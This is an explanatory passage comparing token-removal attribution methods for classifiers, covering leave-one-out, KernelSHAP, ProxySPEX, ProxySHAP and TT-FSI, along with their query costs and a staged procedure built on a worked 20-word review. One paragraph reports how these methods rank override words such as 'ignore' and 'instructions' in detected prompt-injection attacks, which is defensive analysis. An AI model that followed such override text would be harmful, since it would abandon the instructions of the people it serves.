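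2. It trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it.
3. It calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly.
4. It keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the R² of the full set on sentiment classification and image captioning.
5. If this improves predictions on held-out masks, it fits the remaining coefficients again to the recorded outputs.

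Only the first step uses queries. The third is simple because each split in a tree tests whether one word is present. The method starts from the ends of the branches. At each split, it averages the two branches' coefficients to get those of the sets without that word, and takes half their difference to get those of the sets that also contain it.

In the "never fails" game, a tree could split on "never" and then on "fails". In the branch where "never" is present, the average is 0.5 and the coefficient of "fails" is 2.0. In the branch where it is missing, they are −0.5 and −1.5. The coefficient of "never" is half the difference between the two averages, or 0.5. The coefficient of the pair is half the difference between the two coefficients of "fails", or 1.75.

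#### Why the trees need hierarchy

At each step, a decision tree splits on the word that most reduces the prediction error. To find a pair, it usually has to split on one of the two words first. In the running example, splitting on "never" removes only 7% of the variance, but this is enough for the tree to find the pair. If "never" and "fails" had single-word coefficients of zero, splitting on either word would not reduce the error at first, and the tree could find the pair only by chance.

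*ProxySPEX* confirms this weakness with artificial functions. The trees did poorly when the function consisted of ten random groups of five words and none of their subsets. They did far better than random forests, neural networks and linear regression when the function also included all the subsets.

Ordinary synergy and redundancy are hierarchical in the Fourier form. If two words add 3 to the output only when both are present, the pair and each word all have coefficients of 0.75. If either word alone is enough to add 3, each word's coefficient is still 0.75, but the pair's is −0.75. In both cases, splitting on one of the words helps immediately. Negation is harder because the effect of one word reverses when the other is present, so the average effects of the two words can be close to zero.

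#### The evidence for hierarchy

*ProxySPEX* measures hierarchy with the direct subset rate. For each of the k largest coefficients, it forms every subset that leaves out exactly one word of the combination and calculates the share of these subsets whose coefficients are also among the k largest. The rate is the average of these shares. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty set scores 1 by convention, and {1} and {2} score 1 because their only such subset, the empty set, is on the list. {1, 3} scores one half because {1} is on the list but {3} isn't. The rate is 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

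The rate was consistently above 80% for 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. The coefficients came from SPEX, run until R² exceeded 0.9. SPEX is a fair choice because it doesn't assume hierarchy.

But a rate of 80% isn't strong evidence on its own, since each one-word combination scores 1 as long as the empty set is on the list. A list with the empty set, 80 single words and 20 pairs would have a rate of 80% even if none of the words in the pairs were also listed separately. A stricter measure in the same paper is more convincing: the share of combinations that can be built up one word at a time with every intermediate combination also on the list. It was close to 100% for both tasks, but would be only 80% in the example above.

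#### Results

For the sentiment test, *ProxySPEX* used the same DistilBERT classifier and 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words. It used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂ n masks, which is about 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word review. SPEX with the settings above needs 35,328 masks.

The additive baseline was LASSO, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. Across the sentiment task, two question-answering tasks and image captioning, the R² of ProxySPEX was on average roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of masks increased, even after LASSO had stopped. SPEX matched LASSO only at the larger numbers of masks.

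ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries on sentiment classification and image captioning. The time saving was smaller because training the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX ran about three times as fast as SPEX with DistilBERT and about five times as fast with the larger image-captioning model.

In the removal test, removing the words that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those that additive methods selected. Choosing these words is harder with interaction scores, because the effect of removing one word depends on which others are missing. The paper uses integer programming to find the best set of yes-or-no choices, which takes little time compared with running the classifier.

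Because LASSO and ProxySPEX learn from the same kind of random group masks, the improvement must come from modelling interactions. The experiments don't include leave-one-out, so they don't directly test whether removing groups is better than removing one token at a time. The paper also notes that interactions are harder for people to interpret than single-word scores, and 200 coefficients are a lot to read for one film review.

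### Newer methods from 2026

Thies and colleagues also use a tree-based proxy but calculate interaction scores differently. Extracting Fourier coefficients can take work that grows as 4 to the power of the tree's depth, which is over a million for a depth of 10. Their method, ProxySHAP, instead treats each end point of a tree as a rule about which words are present and which are missing. A formula gives each rule's contribution to a Shapley or Banzhaf interaction, and adding these up gives the exact score for the tree. The work for one score grows only with the number of nodes in the trees, so deeper trees remain practical.

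This speeds up the arithmetic after the queries, but ProxySHAP can also reach a given accuracy with fewer queries. In tests on 54 datasets, including tables, images and text, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX with the same number of queries. Exact answers for comparison were available only for inputs with at most 25 features or for certain models, such as decision trees. In many of the tests on tables, the model being explained was made of boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based proxy. Thies and colleagues found that ProxySHAP also did better on other models, but these results are still weak evidence about neural classifiers and 300-word reviews.

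ProxySHAP can also correct for the proxy's errors. The true interaction score equals the proxy's score plus the score of the difference between the classifier and the proxy, and ProxySHAP estimates this second score from the same masks. With every possible mask, the result would be exact. With fewer masks, the correction can add more error than it removes, especially for large combinations and long texts. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, so it helps little with long reviews unless the classifier can be queried a very large number of times.

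*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) speeds up the arithmetic for exact Faith-Shap scores, but it still requires the outputs for all 2ⁿ combinations of features. The scores are Möbius terms plus a correction whose weights depend only on the sizes of the sets involved. The method can therefore process the features one at a time while keeping track of two sizes. It uses a tensor train, which represents a huge table of numbers as a chain of small tables.

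Calculating scores for combinations of up to three features took 25 milliseconds on a table with 14 features, compared with 2 seconds for an existing exact method and 7 seconds for the direct formula. With 20 features, it took 8 seconds, while the existing method ran out of memory and the direct formula would have taken more than an hour. Kim and Lee tested only tabular data, but the same calculation would work for a short text.

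Querying the classifier would then take most of the time. For a 20-word sentence, a classifier that processes 1,000 texts per second would need about 17 minutes to produce the outputs, while the calculation itself would take 8 seconds. Kim and Lee put the practical limit at about 25 features, which would require 33.5 million queries. For text, the method is probably most useful for computing exact scores for short sentences, which researchers can use to check approximations such as ProxySHAP.

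## When is the extra computation worth its cost?

Leave-one-out needs n + 1 queries for a text of n tokens, while methods that test tokens together either need more queries or introduce sampling error. The table shows the number of queries for texts of three lengths, counting each word as one token.

| Method | 20 words | 100 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 21 | 101 | 401 |
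| KernelSHAP with 512 masks | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| ProxySPEX, 2 × n × log₂ n masks | 173 | 1,329 | 6,915 |
| ProxySPEX, 8 × n × log₂ n masks | 692 | 5,315 | 27,660 |
| Every single and pair removal | 211 | 5,051 | 80,201 |
| Every subset | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰ | about 10¹²⁰ |

Delaunay limits KernelSHAP to 512 masks, which keeps the amount of computation constant but makes the scores less reliable as the text gets longer. At 400 words, KernelSHAP has to estimate 400 scores from 512 outputs. Even on ten of the much shorter texts in his study, the ranking changed when he doubled the number of masks to 1,024. The 512-mask and 1,024-mask rankings had a correlation of 0.84 for questions with several options and 0.81 for yes-or-no questions. With only 128 masks, the correlations with the 1,024-mask ranking were 0.67 and 0.63. These figures measure stability, since the ranking from 1,024 masks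 is also an estimate.

The two budgets for ProxySPEX are the smallest and largest in *ProxySPEX*. They follow a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the study of how few measurements are enough to reconstruct a signal that is mostly zeros. Under this rule, the number of measurements grows with the number of nonzero coefficients multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidates. *ProxySPEX* assumes that the number of nonzero coefficients is proportional to n. It acknowledges that the results from compressed sensing don't strictly apply to its method, so 5,315 queries may be too few for some 100-word reviews and more than others need.

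### From queries to waiting time

The smallest of Delaunay's decision models took a median of 26 milliseconds to choose among several options. If queries ran one at a time at that speed, explaining a 100-word text would take 2.6 seconds with leave-one-out, 13 seconds with 512 masks and 2.3 minutes with the larger ProxySPEX budget. For 400 words, leave-one-out would take 10 seconds, the larger ProxySPEX budget 12 minutes and testing every pair of words 35 minutes. Testing every subset of a 20-word text would take more than seven hours.

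Assuming a constant time per query is a simplification, because longer texts take longer to process and deleting words shortens them. Model size can matter even more. Delaunay's largest model took almost two seconds per query, so leave-one-out on 100 words would take over three minutes.

Delaunay also reports that 512 masks take a total of 1.3 to 3.2 seconds with the fast decision models. Gemma4-8B, an ordinary language model, takes about 15 seconds when he reads its probabilities for the first output token, and 4 to 41 minutes when it writes out its answer. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning take the longest.

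The shortest of these times look too low. His fastest model handled at most 40 requests per second, so 512 requests should take about 13 seconds, or 7 to 9 seconds with the savings he reports from reusing stored outputs. The 41 minutes is the time for 512 queries at 4.9 seconds each, without any savings. Without savings for either model, the fastest decision model is about 190 times as fast as Gemma4-8B with written reasoning, whereas the reported totals imply a factor of almost 1,900. Still, 13 seconds is a reasonable wait to understand a single decision.

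### What batching, caching and larger units save

Running queries in parallel or in batches shortens the wait only if the hardware has spare capacity. On Delaunay's single consumer graphics card, parallel requests raised the fastest model's speed from 39.3 to only 40.0 requests per second, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 19.7 to 21.7. He notes that data-centre software built for batches would behave differently. Batching doesn't reduce the number of queries, or the bill from a service that charges for each one. It also works best when a method chooses its masks in advance, as leave-one-out, KernelSHAP and ProxySPEX do, because a search that uses each result to choose the next removal has to wait for that result.

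Caching stores every output so that the classifier never has to process the same altered text twice. Delaunay reports that this avoided 30% to 45% of the masked queries. But caching can't reduce the number of different texts a method needs to test, and it is safe only while the classifier stays the same. Delaunay stores each output with a fingerprint of the model's weights, which prevents old results from being reused after an update. Users of a commercial service usually can't see the weights and may not notice an update.

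Using larger units reduces computation the most. Dividing a 400-word review into 20 sentences moves it from the last column of the table to the first, so testing every pair takes 211 queries instead of 80,201. *ProxySPEX* uses sentences as units for a question-answering task with 64 to 128 sentences per input. But the number of subsets still doubles with every added unit, and the explanation can't show the separate effects of "never" and "fails" if they are in the same sentence.

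Scoring whole words instead of fragments loses little detail. When Delaunay scored fragments, the average comprehensiveness of leave-one-out, LIME and both versions of KernelSHAP changed by at most 0.02. For most purposes, splitting words into fragments probably adds queries with little benefit.

### A staged procedure

You can start with leave-one-out and run more queries only when a check shows a problem. Here is an invented 20-word review as an example: "The script is brilliant, the photography is superb, and her acting never fails to impress anyone who sees this film."

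Suppose that "brilliant" and "superb" each add 3 to the log-odds of the positive label when alone, and also add 3 in total when together. As before, "never" alone subtracts 2.5 and "fails" alone subtracts 3.0, but together they add 1.5. The other words have no effect, and an empty text has log-odds of 0.

| Words removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| none | 4.5 |
| never | 0.0 |
| fails | 0.5 |
| brilliant | 4.5 |
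| superb | 4.5 |
| never, fails | 3.0 |
| everything except never, fails | 1.5 |
| everything | 0.0 |

#### Step 1: score each word (21 queries)

Leave-one-out gives "never" a score of 4.5, "fails" 4.0 and every other word zero. Someone who stopped here would conclude that the classifier ignored "brilliant" and "superb", and couldn't tell from the scores that this was wrong.

#### Step 2: remove the evidence together (3 queries)

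Removing "never" and "fails" together lowers the log-odds by 1.5, although their scores add up to 8.5, so the two words must interact. Removing the other 18 words lowers the log-odds by 3.0, although each scores zero, so they must contain evidence that leave-one-out missed. Removing everything lowers the log-odds by 4.5, which equals 1.5 + 3.0. The phrase and the rest of the text therefore seem to contribute independently. If you only want to know how much the phrase contributes, you can stop after these 24 queries.

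This check can miss interactions that cancel out among the words it removes together. Suppose the other 18 words also included a pair that added 3 only when both words were present. Each of those two words would score 3, and removing all 18 words would lower the log-odds by 6.0, which equals the sum of their scores, so the check would miss the redundancy between "brilliant" and "superb". It can also raise a false alarm, because a text missing 18 of its 20 words may produce an odd output for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

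#### Step 3: fit an additive model (300 queries)

The next step is to fit one score per word to the outputs for 200 random masks and test the predictions on another 100. With enough masks, "brilliant" and "superb" would get 1.5 each, "never" 1.0 and "fails" 0.5. These scores recover the two words that leave-one-out missed. But if the masks keep each word with probability one half, no additive model can reach an R² above about 0.28 on this review.

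A low R² can also mean that there were too few masks. One can test this by adding more and fitting the model again. If R² stops rising while it is still low, the scores probably can't represent what the classifier does. *ProxySPEX* interprets the plateau of its additive baseline this way.

A high R² isn't conclusive either, because random masks almost never remove all the praise from a review that repeats it many times. It helps to include some test texts with all the words of similar meaning removed.

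#### Step 4: add pairs if the error remains (10 queries)

We can run the classifier on all 16 combinations of the four words that scored highest in step 3, leaving the other words in place. The first two steps already provide six of the outputs. The results give a pair term of +7.0 for "never" and "fails", −3.0 for "brilliant" and "superb", and zero for the other four pairs. With these two pair terms, the model predicts every output in this example, though some error would remain with a real classifier.

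This step can't find interactions that involve words outside the selected four. Delaunay uses a similar procedure with up to 64 queries, enough to test every combination of six words. He tested it on his medical notes with interchangeable code words. With two code words, the Shapley interaction index on log-odds identified the pair and the negative sign of their interaction in all 28 cases. With three, it recovered the complete pattern in 25 of 28 cases, compared with 16 when he used probabilities.

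A pair test that takes less computation, using only the full text and versions with one or two words removed, recovered the complete pattern for three code words in just 3.6% of cases. When any two code words are removed, the third is still enough for the label. The method in the table of queries that removes every single word and every pair has the same weakness. On a 100-word text, it could use 5,051 queries and still miss evidence that the text states three times.

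Probabilities are sometimes a better scale than log-odds for this step. When two code words had to occur together, the interaction index found the pair in all 26 cases using probabilities, but in 92% using log-odds. Delaunay attributes the misses to small changes in probabilities near zero, which log-odds magnify.

All four steps take 334 queries, or about 9 seconds at 26 milliseconds each. Testing every pair in a text this short would take only 211 queries, so the procedure saves more on longer texts. For a 400-word review, the first two steps take 404 queries, and many explanations may not need the other two.

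### When leave-one-out is enough

Leave-one-out works well when one word decides the outcome. In Delaunay's notes with a single code word, it ranked that word first every time, as did LIME and KernelSHAP with far more queries. When two words had to occur together, it always found both, although their scores count the joint effect twice. But when two code words were interchangeable, only 71% of its two top-ranked words were correct, compared with 100% for KernelSHAP.

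Short texts have less room for repeated evidence, but Brom's calendar request contains some in only eight words. You can test every subset of a text of up to nine words with at most 512 queries, so there is little reason to rely on leave-one-out if the result matters.

Leave-one-out is probably most useful for screening many texts. At 26 milliseconds per query, it would take 44 minutes to score 1,000 reviews of 100 words each, while KernelSHAP with 512 masks would take 3.7 hours and ProxySPEX with the larger budget would take 38 hours. Errors on individual reviews matter less if the aim is to find words that a classifier often misuses. You can then apply the later steps to the few reviews that look suspicious.

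Delaunay's results on prompt injection, where a user tries to override a language model's instructions, also support this use. In detected attacks, typical command words such as "ignore" and "instructions" made up 33% of the top-ranked words for leave-one-out, 23% for KernelSHAP on log-odds and 9% for KernelSHAP on probabilities. This is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because the classifier may have relied on other words. But an analyst who wants to locate the suspicious part of a message would get more help from leave-one-out, which also needs the least computation.

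### When it is risky

With negation, a reader may take the 4.0 for "fails" to mean that the classifier treats the word as praise. Removing the whole phrase takes one more query and prevents this mistake.

Repeated evidence is more dangerous because the relevant words can disappear from the explanation altogether. Words that each add separate evidence can also seem less important than they are when the classifier is almost certain of its answer. In Delaunay's illustration, removing one of two warning signs from a medical note lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Measuring the change in log-odds takes no extra queries, so it is usually worth doing when the classifier returns enough decimal places, although it doesn't help when two words are interchangeable.

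Leave-one-out is least suitable for showing that a word did not matter. Removing "she" from a CV may leave a classifier's score unchanged because "her" and "chairwoman" are still in the text, so a company can't use that result to show that its classifier ignored the applicant's gender. A fairer test would remove all such words together, but it would still cover only the words that someone thought to remove.

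It takes far more queries to show that a word has no effect than to show that it has one. Two queries, one with the word and one without it, are enough to show that removing the word changes a decision. Showing that a word in a 20-word text has no effect in any combination with the other words requires querying the classifier on all 1,048,576 subsets of the text's words.

### Predicting a removal instead of running it

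Training a model to predict the effect of removing text might also save queries. Li and colleagues tested this with the language model Qwen3-8B. They added a hint with a randomly chosen letter, such as "The answer is B", to multiple-choice questions and recorded the model's answers with and without it. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the answer would be.

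Building the training set of 12,642 examples took about 25,000 runs of the original model. The trained copy's predictions were completely correct on 83.4% of 1,395 new questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a different model of similar size, reached 58.1% after the same training. Without training, Qwen3-8B reached 8.9%. It predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in 8.6% of cases, but the answer actually changed in about two-thirds of them.

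Li and colleagues conclude that models can learn to explain themselves better than other models can explain them. The reverse test supports this, but by a smaller margin. A trained copy of Llama predicted Llama's answers correctly 63.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Qwen.

The trained copy may have this advantage because it is given the whole question and can predict what the original would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Its answer will usually match the original's, while another model's often won't. This would be a real ability to predict the effect of one kind of removal, but it might not extend to arbitrary words in a film review, because the experiment covers only one sentence in a fixed position.

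Prediction also gives less information than measurement, because the trained model predicts which label the original model would give but not how much that label's probability would change. Without the probability changes, you can't calculate leave-one-out scores or interactions, or notice that a word weakened the evidence without changing the label.

Prediction also doesn't save much computation in this design. Each prediction requires running a model with 8 billion parameters, and measuring the effect directly takes only two runs, one with the hint and one without. To save substantially more, one prediction would have to replace many removals, for example by naming all the words that affect a decision. Li and colleagues didn't test predictions of this kind.

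Errors would also add up over a whole text. Suppose removing either of two words in a 100-word review would change the label, and a model wrongly predicts a change for one in ten of the others. It would predict about ten false changes alongside the two real ones. Li and colleagues recommend checking such predictions against direct experiments when the stakes are high. Checking a single word or phrase takes at most two queries.
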